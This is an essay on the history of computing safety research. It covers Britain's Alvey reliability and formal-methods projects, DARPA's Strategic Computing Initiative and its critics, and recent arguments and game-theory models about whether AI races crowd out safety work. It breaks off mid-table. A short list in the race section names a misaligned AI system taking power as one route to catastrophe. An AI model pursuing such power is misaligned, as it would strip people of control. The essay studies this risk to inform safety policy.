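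The clearest example of safety research in the programme was at City University in London. It began in February 1985 with a three-year grant of £24,000 to Peter Mellor, according to the Centre for Software Reliability's *Software Reliability Modelling Study* (2004). Mellor and his colleagues wrote software to analyse failure records, surveyed existing standards, and worked out how companies should collect failure data. A much larger project ran from 1986 to 1990. City's partners were GEC and its software company, British Aerospace, ICL, Logica, the National Centre of Systems Reliability, Newcastle University and Trent Polytechnic. City's share was £750,000, according to the Centre for Software Reliability's *Software Reliability Modelling*.

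Both projects worked on reliability growth models, which estimate how often a program will fail in future from its record of failures during testing, while engineers are repairing each fault they find. Suppose a new program runs for 20 hours and fails. The engineers repair the fault, and the program runs for another 25 hours before it fails again. They repair that fault too, and the next failure comes after 33 more hours. The failure rate seems to have dropped from 0.05 an hour (one failure in 20 hours) to 0.04 and then 0.03. A reliability growth model would use this record to estimate the failure rate after the third repair.

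One of the oldest models, which Jelinski and Moranda proposed in 1972, assumes that every fault adds the same amount to the failure rate. Each repair therefore lowers the rate by 0.01. The rate is now 0.02, so the next failure should come after about 50 hours. Two faults remain, and once the engineers have repaired them, the program will never fail again.

Another model assumes that each repair cuts the failure rate by the same proportion, here a fifth, because the most troublesome faults tend to show up first. It fits the three observations nearly as well, predicting the third failure at 31 hours instead of 33. But it puts the next failure at 39 hours, and after five repairs it still predicts one about every 61 hours. The two models therefore differ on whether the program will ever be safe to leave alone. Real failure times vary widely around their average, so three of them are too few to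 show which model is right.

City took on this problem. There were many models, none was dependably better than the others, and nobody could tell beforehand which would suit a particular program. The researchers developed ways to check a model's predictions against what then happened, so a user could fit many models to the same failures and rely on whichever was proving accurate for that program. The centre regards this as a major achievement of the project. It was an advance because engineers could now have evidence that a prediction deserved trust.

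Growth models are useful for a telephone exchange, but they can't by themselves show that the software of a nuclear reactor is safe enough. Jones and Thomas point out that a later international standard, IEC 61508, allows the most critical control functions no more than one failure in 100 million hours, which is more than 11,000 years. No one can test a program for long enough to observe a rate that low.

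The second City study used the results of the first, as did three later projects under ESPRIT, the European Commission's programme. Safety research that began with funding from Britain's response to Japan thus continued as international work, though with European rather than Japanese partners.

### Formal methods

A mathematical proof offers a different kind of evidence. At a railway level crossing, for example, the barrier must be down whenever a train is on the road. An engineer who uses formal methods first writes that rule in mathematical notation, as the specification. The program has four operations: lower the barrier, raise it, admit a train, and record that the train has left. The engineer then proves that the rule holds at the start, when the crossing is empty, and that no operation can break it. "Raise" does nothing while a train is present, and "admit" does nothing unless the barrier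 is down. The rule therefore holds after any sequence of operations, including those no tester would think of trying. The proof doesn't cover a broken barrier or a rule that was wrong to begin with.

Britain was strong in this field before the Tokyo conference. Tony Hoare had laid much of the foundation for reasoning about programs in this way, and Robin Milner's LCF system became the model for many later proof assistants, which help people construct and check proofs. A SERC research programme that began in 1977 had been supporting theories of parallel computing and ways to specify and verify parallel systems. Rob Witty, who had helped coordinate that programme, became deputy to David Talbot, Alvey's director of software engineering, and brought the interest in formal methods with him. Alvey therefore gave more money to an existing line of safety research.

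Jones and Thomas are enthusiasts with a personal stake in this history. Cliff Jones helped to develop VDM, one of the main notations for writing specifications, and Martyn Thomas co-founded Praxis, a company that used it. Both were connected with Alvey's largest software project, IPSE 2.5, an "integrated project support environment", or set of tools for managing the whole development of a program. Jones had put together a partnership of three industrial organisations when he learned that they were merging, and that their planned contributions were too large for a single board to defend. Brian Warboys of ICL rescued the proposal at the last minute. In 1985 Pattie gave the cost as £5.5 million and named ICL, STC, Praxis and Manchester University among the partners.

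Researchers at Manchester and SERC's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory produced a proof assistant called Mural. The Winfrith Atomic Energy Establishment took a licence for it, so at least one Alvey tool reached an organisation with an obvious interest in safety. Alvey also paid for a handbook to help engineers choose between notations. According to Hansard, another minister, John Butcher, told the Commons in November 1985 that he expected prototype tools for formal specification, testing and quality measurement within two years.

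Formal methods spread to other parts of the programme. Flagship, a £16 million project on computer architecture for knowledge-based systems and the most expensive in Alvey, gradually introduced the formal method VDM. *The use of VDM within the Alvey Flagship project* (1988) explains that the team wanted some practical benefit from formal methods and was not trying to research them. Such work improved the quality of a large system, but it would not appear in any count of safety projects.

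Oakley later called the move of formal methods from universities into industry the main achievement of Alvey's software programme. He predicted economic consequences on the scale of the nineteenth-century revolution in civil engineering, but these did not follow. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) found that software had become more reliable through the usual practices of engineering: careful inspection of designs, a wide range of tests, and the steady removal of errors from products already in use. His finding carries weight because he had more reason than almost anyone to hope that formal methods were responsible.

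The methods did succeed in a few specialised areas. Praxis used VDM and other notations to build an information system for the air traffic controllers of five London airports. According to Jones and Thomas, the system failed so rarely that after some years the controllers' organisation asked Praxis to retrain its staff to restart it.

Alvey deserves only some of the credit for such cases. STC's laboratory had hired Jones as a consultant in 1980, and the company trained more than 200 engineers in VDM and the mathematics behind it over two or three years. Some of the people behind that effort later moved to Praxis. IBM signed a contract with Oxford University in 1981 to use formal methods on one of its most profitable products. Industry was already taking up these ideas, and Alvey probably helped them spread faster and more widely.

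### The safety of knowledge-based systems

The IKBS strand was the part of Alvey closest to what people now call AI, and it had 103 projects, more than any other strand. Keliher describes its research themes, its committees and its five clubs for researchers, which covered knowledge-based systems, logic programming, computer architecture, speech and language, and vision. He mentions no work on the safety of the systems themselves.

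Formal methods would not have filled that gap. An expert system can apply its rules correctly and still give a wrong answer, because the rules themselves are wrong or incomplete. The imaginary garage program of 1981 would diagnose a bad battery in any car that had dim lights and failed to crank, even if the real fault was a corroded cable, and a proof that the program followed its rules would not reveal the mistake.

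Several projects did apply AI to safety in other fields. Westland Helicopters and two partners received £1.4 million for a system to monitor the condition of helicopter gearboxes. Another group received £2.1 million to help operators under heavy workload and stress, such as pilots. A proposal for assessing alarms in real time, backed by a London hospital and City University among others, reached the shortlist of seven for Alvey's large demonstration projects. The directorate chose four others, including a word processor that would take dictation. Keliher doesn't say why the alarm project wasn't chosen.

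One of the four winners was a £7 million project to build a system containing all the social security rules, so that members of the public could find out from a machine in a library or supermarket what benefits they were entitled to. A wrong answer could have left a family without its income. But the controversy Keliher reports was about the risk to jobs, because staff at the Department of Health and Social Security saw the system as a threat to their future.

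Some of the 103 projects may have looked at bad advice from expert systems in passing, but Alvey seems not to have treated AI safety as a subject in its own right. Rivalry is a poor explanation, because the Japanese planners had at least listed a runaway computer among the dangers to guard against. A more likely reason is that few British expert systems were in serious use yet. Commercial impatience may also have contributed. When an Alvey official tried to interest the steering committee in research on how people use computers, one member replied, "If it won't help sell my products today, I'm not interested".

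### Rules for safety-critical software

In 1986 the Advisory Council for Applied Research and Development (ACARD), which advised the government, published a report on software and British competitiveness. Its main argument was commercial, based on foreign competition. Keliher quotes its finding that software often made up three-quarters of the lifetime cost of a large custom-built system, and its forecast that Britain's trade deficit in software would reach £2 billion a year by 1990. But the council also covered safety-critical software, meaning programs whose failure could kill or injure people, and wanted mathematical methods and certification for the most dangerous of them. The Alvey software directorate was in touch with the council's working group and used such contacts to promote software quality.

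The first strict rule came from the Ministry of Defence, in a new standard for safety-critical software called 00-55. In April 1989 a defence minister told the Commons that the ministry had not yet decided how far the standard would make formal methods compulsory, according to Hansard. The draft that followed in May required contractors to specify and verify such software formally. Several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw it, but the ministry issued it as an interim standard in 1991 and in full in 1997. A later version recommended civil standards instead.

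Civil departments moved more slowly. In June 1990 a government committee on software engineering launched *SafeIT*, a consultation paper on the safety of computer-controlled systems. The Department of Trade and Industry, which had been Alvey's parent department, ran the consultation with the Health and Safety Executive. The minister's answer in Hansard's *Safety-critical software* (1990) describes the plan as a general framework from which each industry would develop its own standards. It does not attribute any part of the plan's origins to Alvey. The link was probably indirect. A demand for formal methods would have been unrealistic without tools and trained people, which Alvey had helped to produce.

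Regulators could also bring more money to the problem than researchers could. The American company Westinghouse had written about 100,000 lines of software for the emergency protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station without a formal specification. The British nuclear inspectorate then insisted on formal verification. The work lasted from 1989 to 1993, occupied more than 80 people at its height and cost £7 million, according to Jones and Thomas. That was about nine times what City University received from Alvey for its reliability research. Much of the expense came from translating the existing documents into mathematics by hand, which the analysts could have avoided if the designers had used formal methods from the start.

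### Safety's share of the spending

Nobody can say exactly how much of Alvey's money went to safety research. The directorate had no budget line for it and kept quiet about how it divided funds between areas, to avoid "dissension". Even the total for IKBS was uncertain. Its director announced £43.3 million at the 1986 conference, but official figures that year and the next were about £10 million lower, apparently because they left out overheads. In March 1986 departmental inspectors found that the directorate still had no central system for recording project information. Its computers also broke down often, and staff lost the work they were typing.

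A reasonable guess is that safety research received a few per cent of Alvey's money. It received at least the £774,000 of City University's two grants, about 0.4 per cent of the £200 million of public money. Software engineering as a whole took 16 per cent, but much of that went on general programming tools, so safety's share was far smaller. Adding the full cost of IPSE 2.5 to City's grants gives about £6.3 million, just under 2 per cent of the £350 million programme. This counts too much of IPSE 2.5, but it leaves out City's partners and the smaller projects on formal methods. Including research on how people use computers, on which Alvey spent some £11 million, would raise the estimate.

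Without a similar estimate for the years before 1983, the figure can't show whether safety's share of British computing research rose or fell. The evidence suggests that safety research grew in absolute terms. City's reliability projects, Mural and the handbook were all new work that Alvey paid for, and neither Keliher nor Jones and Thomas describe a safety project that lost its funding to the programme. Skilled people were perhaps scarcer than money, but Alvey may have helped with that too. Stansell reported in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* that the programme had won praise for drawing leading scientists back to Britain.

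### What Alvey achieved

A team from the universities of Manchester and Sussex officially evaluated Alvey from 1983 to 1990. Luke Georghiou, a member of the team, recalls that they judged that the programme had largely met its technical aims. It had also built a large research community and set a pattern for cooperation between universities and industry. But their overall conclusion was gloomy, because the companies that were supposed to benefit were in decline.

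*Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (1993), by Ray, another of the evaluators, quotes their final report of 1991, which calls competitiveness the "major disappointment". British firms had lost market share during the programme, and major ones had passed partly or wholly into foreign ownership. Alvey therefore failed by the standard ministers had used to justify it. Even in chips, which received the most money, one of Alvey's directors expected Britain to finish two or three years behind the United States and Japan, though he thought the gap would have been wider without Alvey and ESPRIT.

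Ray thinks Britain misread Japan, which it was copying. Japanese companies had worked together mainly to catch up with known Western technology, and they generally didn't share work that was close to a product. Alvey asked competing British companies to share research that was much further from the market, in the hope that products would follow. In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley admits that few commercially successful products had appeared, but he puts more of the blame on the economy, arguing that years of high interest rates had discouraged companies from investing in products.

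National pride also did some damage. The directorate bought a new and untried GEC computer in bulk for its researchers, for no reason, according to Ostler, other than patriotism. Oakley himself called it "an expensive mistake", and it hurt the IKBS researchers more than the software engineers. Georghiou remembers a project that stalled because its contract required British hardware. People compared the British machine to a Trabant and its American equivalent to a Ferrari.

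Nearly everyone agreed that cooperation was Alvey's success. Only three of Keliher's sixty or so interviewees criticised it, although the directorate's monitoring officers rated it average or worse in nearly three-fifths of the software projects. Georghiou credits a demonstration project at Racal with an important step towards the mobile telephone service that became Vodafone. This is doubtful, since the service opened in 1985 and Alvey had announced its first big joint project only the year before. Georghiou now says that a national AI programme needs more than research money, including systematic attention to ethical issues.

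Stansell reported in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* that a committee set up by industry and government to plan a successor to Alvey asked for $1.5 billion, almost half of it to help people apply the technology. The government agreed to much less. Ostler puts the successor programme at under £60 million over three years, which cut public spending from about £40 million a year to less than £20 million. He thought it naive to gather a community of researchers around a five-year programme and then expect the market to support them.

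## The American answer to Japan: the Strategic Computing Initiative

The United States answered Japan's Fifth Generation project with a military programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency), ran it from 1983 to 1993. It put $1 billion into the programme on top of its usual computing budget, hoping to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reconstructs the programme's history from interviews and from papers that former staff had kept. DARPA commissioned the book and later withdrew its funding, so the two historians had unusual access and little reason to flatter the agency.

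### Selling the threat

The idea came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. He thought lean funding in the 1970s had left university researchers with good ideas they could not pursue, and he wanted a large increase in funding. He took this to Robert Cooper, DARPA's new director, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was presenting its plans in Tokyo. Kahn's first written proposal, in September 1982, used Japan to justify the cost. He argued that the Japanese had overtaken America in memory chips within a decade and were now challenging its lead in AI, "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

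Feigenbaum and McCorduck made the same case to the public in *The Fifth Generation* the following year. Feigenbaum also testified to the House of Representatives' science committee, where he called reasoning machines "the manifest destiny of computing" and recommended DARPA as one of the bodies that could respond. DARPA had long paid for his research, and IntelliCorp, which he had co-founded, later won work under the new programme. Many computer scientists mocked him as Chicken Little, but Congress took him seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, an influential House Armed Services Committee staffer, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, and Battista told him to spend substantially more.

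The trade figures gave Congress some reason to worry. According to *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development*, American imports of Japanese computers rose by 88 per cent in 1982, to $729 million. But Japan bought $777 million worth of American computers that year, and overall, American computer exports were worth about four times as much as imports.

Cooper and Kahn did not share the alarm. They had visited Japan and come back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and taking the wrong approach, but they used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", Cooper later told Roland and Shiman, and he admitted that he had gone to Japan to collect material for the argument. President Reagan signed the bill that funded the programme on 8 December 1983. Some of its supporters were sincere. Michael Dertouzos, who directed a leading computer laboratory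 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was frightened enough to write to the heads of American computer companies. But Cooper, who took the programme to Congress, has said that he used a threat he did not believe in. This is stronger evidence that rivalry was used to sell a programme than anything in the British record.

### What DARPA planned to build

Kahn and Cooper disagreed about what to promise Congress. Kahn wanted to pay for research on chips, parallel computers and AI, and expected useful products to follow in ways nobody could predict. Cooper thought Congress would pay only for results it could picture, so he insisted that the plan include weapons and timetables. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had a colleague, Lynn Conway, rewrite the plan around military applications.

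The result was DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), which estimated the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. It proposed one demonstration project for each of the armed services. The Army would get a vehicle that could drive itself across country on reconnaissance. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate" to help crews swamped with information. The Navy would get a battle management system that would forecast events, suggest what a carrier group should do and explain its reasons. All three needed some mix of machine vision, speech recognition, language understanding and expert systems, which needed much faster parallel computers built from better chips. DARPA expected the demands of these military projects to "pull" the research along.

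The plan gave firm budgets for three years:

| Item ($ million) | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Technology base (AI, computers, chips) | 26 | 50 | 83 |
| Infrastructure | 16 | 27 | 36 |
| Programme support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **50** | **95** | **150** |

DARPA's plan has no separate heading for safety or reliability. The agency treated them as part of performance, and some of its targets were modest. A May 1983 draft, for example, called for a system that could recognise military hardware a mile away with 90 per cent accuracy.

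Japan is absent from the plan's summary and opening chapters. DARPA had already replaced it with the Soviet Union in the May draft, and the final version refers to defending against "massed forces". DARPA could thus cite Japan to members of Congress who worried about trade and the Soviet Union to generals. The reporter Lloyd Schwartz wrote in March 1984 that Pentagon officials were telling Congress to expect "wars by computer", which the side with the better technology would win.

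### The objection from computer scientists

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of an electronic discussion group for people worried about nuclear war, which staff at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto started in October 1981. It was incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", his proposed shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984 three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, wrote an assessment of DARPA's Strategic Computing plan, which the magazine Computers and People (1985) reprinted.

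Ornstein, Smith and Suchman objected to letting machines make critical decisions in war. They did not object to military research as such, and they accepted that AI was an important technology. DARPA had reasoned that battles were becoming too fast for people and too unpredictable for existing computers, so the military needed better computers. The three replied that in some situations there might be no reliable way for either people or machines to decide.

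Their best evidence was the American system for detecting a missile attack, which regularly gave false alarms, including one set off by a moonrise and another by a flock of geese. A failing chip had put random numbers into a message about how many missiles were on their way, and an operator had once loaded a training tape on the wrong machine, so the system treated a simulation as a real attack. Each time, people had had time to use common sense and realise that something was wrong. In its plan, DARPA anticipated missile defences so fast that they would depend almost completely on automation, which would leave nobody time to catch such errors.

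The critics then asked whether a machine could supply the common sense itself. They pointed out that when you give a friend directions to your house, you don't mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres. You trust her to deal with them from experience that neither of you could have listed beforehand. An expert system has only the knowledge that someone thought to write down. The critics concluded that no expert system of the time had the common sense of a small child, and that any might react bizarrely to an event its designers had not foreseen.

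They also disliked the way the plan steered computer science towards military goals on a fixed timetable. This criticism concerns the displacement of open-ended research in general rather than safety research.

### DARPA's side of the argument

DARPA seems never to have answered the assessment formally; Roland and Shiman mention no reply in their account of the dispute. Jon Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* refers to "blustering responses" from the programme's advocates in the Defense Department. Jacky was campaigning against the programme at the time, and the phrase is his opinion of the responses, with no account of their content. The plan and Cooper's testimony are better evidence of what DARPA thought.

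The plan had raised the problem of unforeseen situations before the critics did. DARPA described a radar, used in a recent war, that was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The enemy, who owned the same radar, sent aircraft in groups of four that flew together over the horizon and then split in four directions. The radar kept aiming near their average position, which was now empty sky, and lost all of them. Programmers at home needed several days to write a correction and fly it out.

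DARPA and its critics therefore agreed that existing computers failed when something unexpected happened. DARPA thought more AI would solve this, because troops could quickly change an expert system's rules and use its explanations to see where it had gone wrong. The plan even listed common sense among the things researchers were learning to put into rules.

This is a reasonable answer for the radar, where a mistake means losing track of a few aircraft, but a poor one for nuclear missiles, where the first mistake could start a nuclear war. If the radar had been an expert system, an operator could have added a rule after the first attack to track each aircraft separately once a group splits up, and within an hour the radar would have been ready for the second attack. But this quick repair would not have prevented the first failure, and the radar would fail again when the enemy thought of another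 trick.

In April 1984, Cooper and other officials told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a space-based missile defence might have to fire before anyone could consult the president. "Perhaps we should run R2-D2 for President in the 1990s", said Senator Paul Tsongas. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake, and Cooper replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake". Biden said Cooper had just lost his support. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman quoted the exchange as proof that even officials close to the field had unrealistic faith in computers. They could not have known that Cooper privately thought Star Wars would not work and was defending it out of loyalty.

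### Whether anything changed

The criticism seems to have changed neither the programme's funding nor its plans. The budget nearly doubled for 1985, to the $95 million DARPA had planned. According to Roland and Shiman, opposition from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility gave the programme more credibility in the Pentagon. Officers who read about "killer robots" concluded that DARPA was building something useful.

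By the end of 1984 DARPA had handed its work on missile defence to a new Star Wars office. This met part of the critics' concern, since DARPA was no longer responsible for the most dangerous application. But the White House had created the office to protect Star Wars from sceptics in the Pentagon, and Cooper was glad to be rid of technologies he did not expect to succeed in his lifetime. The move did nothing for safety, because the work continued under the new office.

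Doubts from inside the defence establishment had no more effect. In December 1984, when the programme was already a year old, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, endorsed DARPA's military applications. Two panel members, Robert Everett and Frederick Brooks, dissented and doubted that AI was ready. Everett had helped to build America's first computerised air defence system, and Brooks had led the software work on IBM's best-known range of computers. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that nobody could yet solve. Their objections appeared deep in the report.

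Some AI researchers were nervous too, mainly about their own reputation. In a discussion published in AI Magazine (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott described "deep unease" among more experienced researchers, who worried that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. His worst case began with the Strategic Computing Initiative failing five years later.

### What became of the programme

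Early results supported the sceptics. Time magazine reported that the $900,000 self-driving prototype confused shadows with logs, wobbled as it approached gates and got mixed up at intersections. "Sometimes it has a mind of its own", said a manager at Martin Marietta, which built it. The vehicle had trouble with ordinary features of a road, which are much easier to handle than the surprises of war that the critics had in mind.

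Congress passed a deficit-reduction law in 1985, and the resulting cuts disrupted the programme. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought AI had little prospect of early success and cut its funding severely. The agency kept the work on fast parallel computers, which had gone better, and renamed it "high performance computing". Emma Salisbury, writing in War on the Rocks in 2020, describes the programme's "eventual collapse". The programme did fail to achieve machine intelligence, its original goal, but "collapse" is too harsh a word for the rest of its work. The vehicle research contributed to later work on driverless cars. DARPA's most useful AI system of the period, a planning program called DART, scheduled cargo and passengers for the American military in the Gulf War of 1991 and made no decisions about firing weapons.

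### A comparison with Alvey

The military purpose made safety more visible. When Alvey was announced in the House of Lords, nobody asked whether its systems would be reliable. In Washington, senators asked within months of the American programme's start, and computer scientists formed a pressure group and wrote for the general public about the dangers. Star Wars also contributed, because it drew public attention at the same time to the worst case, an accidental nuclear war.

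Visibility did not bring the critics research money, though, partly because they were not seeking it. They thought the problem was political, and that looking for a technical solution was part of the mistake. If DARPA had offered $20 million for research on dependable battle management, they would probably have opposed that too. In Britain, by contrast, City University's reliability researchers and the enthusiasts for formal methods had projects that an official could fund, in a field that the Alvey Committee had already chosen for commercial reasons.

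The American programme is unlikely to have taken money from safety research, because its funds came on top of DARPA's existing computing budget, which Roland and Shiman stress stayed intact. Safety research is more likely to have lost ground relative to AI and computing research, which gained $1 billion while safety gained no comparable sum. But the budget of one programme does not show what the rest of the Pentagon was spending on reliable software. People may have been a tighter constraint than money. DARPA warned in its plan of a shortage of specialists in AI and chip design, and a programme of this size would have competed for them with every other employer, including anyone who wanted to study how such systems fail.

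Alvey's defence side probably helped safety research, but in the American programme the armed services had less influence than one might expect. Roland and Shiman found that neither Kahn nor Cooper had listened very carefully to what the services wanted. Kahn was promoting a technology, and Cooper was inventing uses for it that Congress would support. The weapons that so alarmed the critics were partly a way to win that support.

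## Why a race might displace safety research, and why it might not

Robert Cooper's warnings about Japan helped to win DARPA money from Congress, although he did not believe them. Anyone who argues that rivalry harms safety research therefore has to say whether the harm comes from an actual race or from talk of one. If talk is the cause, politicians could undo much of the harm just by choosing calmer words, but this would change very little if the cause is a real race.

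### A race and the talk of one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. They worried mainly that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. They saw some basis for the narrative, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) put more of the blame on perception. It argued that a general belief in a race was a greater danger to any country than falling behind, because it would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

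A real race can also exist without national rivalry. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage arguing that this race is mostly between American companies, and that the story of a contest with China began as a fiction. If so, hurried safety testing at an American company is poor evidence that national rivalry is to blame, because the company would have had competitors anyway.

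Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count a country as racing only if its decisions about advanced AI are driven mainly by the wish to reach AGI before anyone else. They thought no race had begun by that standard, because governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were giving many leading models away. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still found it "far from clear" that the United States and China were racing, and noted that Washington had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. They said only that China did not appear to be racing in public, which does not rule out a secret programme.

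Talk can also start a race. If American officials announce that they mean to win and that the winner will dominate the world, they give Chinese officials a new reason to speed up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the case for racing could become self-fulfilling in this way.

### How rivalry could reduce safety work

The simplest way a race could displace safety research is by shrinking its budget. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that fierce competition pushes developers to put most of their labour, human and artificial, into making systems more capable and fending off adversaries. Their argument is about incentives, and they give no budget figures to support it. They do mention a suggestive case, in which OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of very advanced AI, reportedly broke the promise, and disbanded the team in 2024.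 But OpenAI had American competitors, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of rivalry with China.

Their argument about deadlines is better. Suppose 100 safety researchers study each generation of AI models, and a new generation arrives every two years. Each generation gets 200 researcher-years of study. If a race halves the interval to one year, the same staff can give each generation only 100. Hiring 50 more people raises the annual budget by half, but each generation still gets only 150 researcher-years, a quarter less than before the race. If the danger depends on how capable the models are, the amount of research per generation matters more than the amount per year, and annual accounts would not show the loss.

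Governments may also use new systems too early. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites an earlier argument that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes something possible, such as tracking an enemy's missiles, because people are still learning how the system goes wrong. Intense competition gives states a reason to deploy new systems during that period.

A race could make safety research less useful even if none of it is cut. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays below the level of capability it knows how to handle. Testing shows how close the system is to that level, but this helps little if nobody is willing to stop. They conclude that racing devalues much of safety research, because so much of it is testing and forecasting. This goes a little too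 far, since a developer that refuses to stop may still use test results to fix a fault or restrict who can use the model.

A government could also keep paying for safety work while changing what it means by safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe:

- A misaligned system takes power.
- People use an obedient system to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
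- A string of smaller disruptions ends in collapse.
- Competitive pressure leads people to hand over more and more decisions to machines.

A security agency would readily study hostile use of AI and war. It would have less reason to study the gradual handover of decisions to AI, because the companies driving it might be the ones the government wants to win. A budget for "safety and security" could therefore grow while research on alignment shrinks. The British and American institutes that test AI models both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, though this does not prove that their spending changed.

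According to Rendall and colleagues, racing also encourages secrecy and would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. Yet they note that during the Cold War, despite deep hostility, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its enemy to lose control of nuclear weapons, and the same should be true of AI. Sharing is harder with AI, though, because some alignment methods also make a model a better product by improving how well it follows instructions, whereas a permissive action link doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

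A race could also displace safety research by weakening regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up oversight of AI to stay ahead. Governments and companies have both made this argument, and companies have an obvious interest in it. Abiri replies that it depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation slows developers down, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Against the first, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The claim that good regulation often helps innovation has weaker support. As Abiri acknowledges, much of the research concerns environmental rules. Such research is a weak guide to the cost of testing an AI model.

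Abiri writes about regulation, but regulation also creates demand for research, as it did for software verification at Sizewell B. If a government drops a testing requirement because China doesn't have one, the people who develop the tests lose customers, even if nobody cuts a research grant.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much caution competitors would give up. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so caution slows a team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and avoids disaster with probability s.

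Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know the two capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Say it goes just below. It will then win and avoid disaster with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. If it holds back, the leader wins and avoids disaster with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. The follower therefore holds back as long as

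s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ.

Subtracting s from both sides and changing the signs gives se ≤ Δ. The most caution the leader can take is therefore s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. The table shows what happens with a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level (s) | Value to follower of holding back | Value to follower of overtaking | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |
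| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

The two values match in each row because the leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 when enmity was 0.4, the follower could overtake at just under 0.6, which is better for it than the 0.48 it would get by holding back.

The technology and the lead are the same in every row, so rivalry framing could raise the risk just by persuading people that the other side's victory would be terrible. But the derivation uses only the follower's enmity, which is easy to miss because Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same level of enmity. If the United States is ahead, American speeches about China reduce American caution in this model only if they make China more hostile in return.

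Enmity also matters when the size of the lead is random. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and both teams know both capabilities. The formulas then give an average risk of disaster of 67 per cent at e = 1 and 42 per cent at e = 0.5. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, the risk is 50 per cent at e = 1 and zero at e = 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that ignorance was safer. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, whereas a team that knows nothing has to choose a level of caution that suits an average race.

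"Racing to the Precipice" does not consider false beliefs, which were the main problem in the 1980s. Suppose a leader is 0.4 ahead but has heard so many warnings about its rival that it thinks its lead is 0.2. With enmity at 0.4, it could choose complete safety, but it will choose a safety level of 0.5. Kahn and Cooper encouraged Congress to make this kind of mistake about Japan.

An important limit of the model is that s measures caution, not research spending. A team lowers s when it releases a system before finishing its tests, which it could do without laying off its safety researchers. Research would enter the model by reducing the speed a team loses for each unit of safety. If new methods halved that loss for both teams, the same steps would give s = 2Δ/e, and the leader in the middle row of the table could be completely safe. Safety research is therefore especially valuable in a race,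 but the model doesn't predict whether anyone will fund it.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that caution always slows a team down. Some British companies adopted formal methods in the 1980s because they expected careful work to save money on large systems. Where careful work does save money, a race gives a team less reason to be careless.

### RAND's version

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, criticised that model for leaving out why countries invest. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, the extra danger reduces both payoffs by c (this c is unrelated to capability). If only one country accelerates, the other gets AGI first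 with probability x, which is less than a half.

The table shows what one country can expect with the illustrative values A = 100, B = 40, x = 0.3 and c = 15.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
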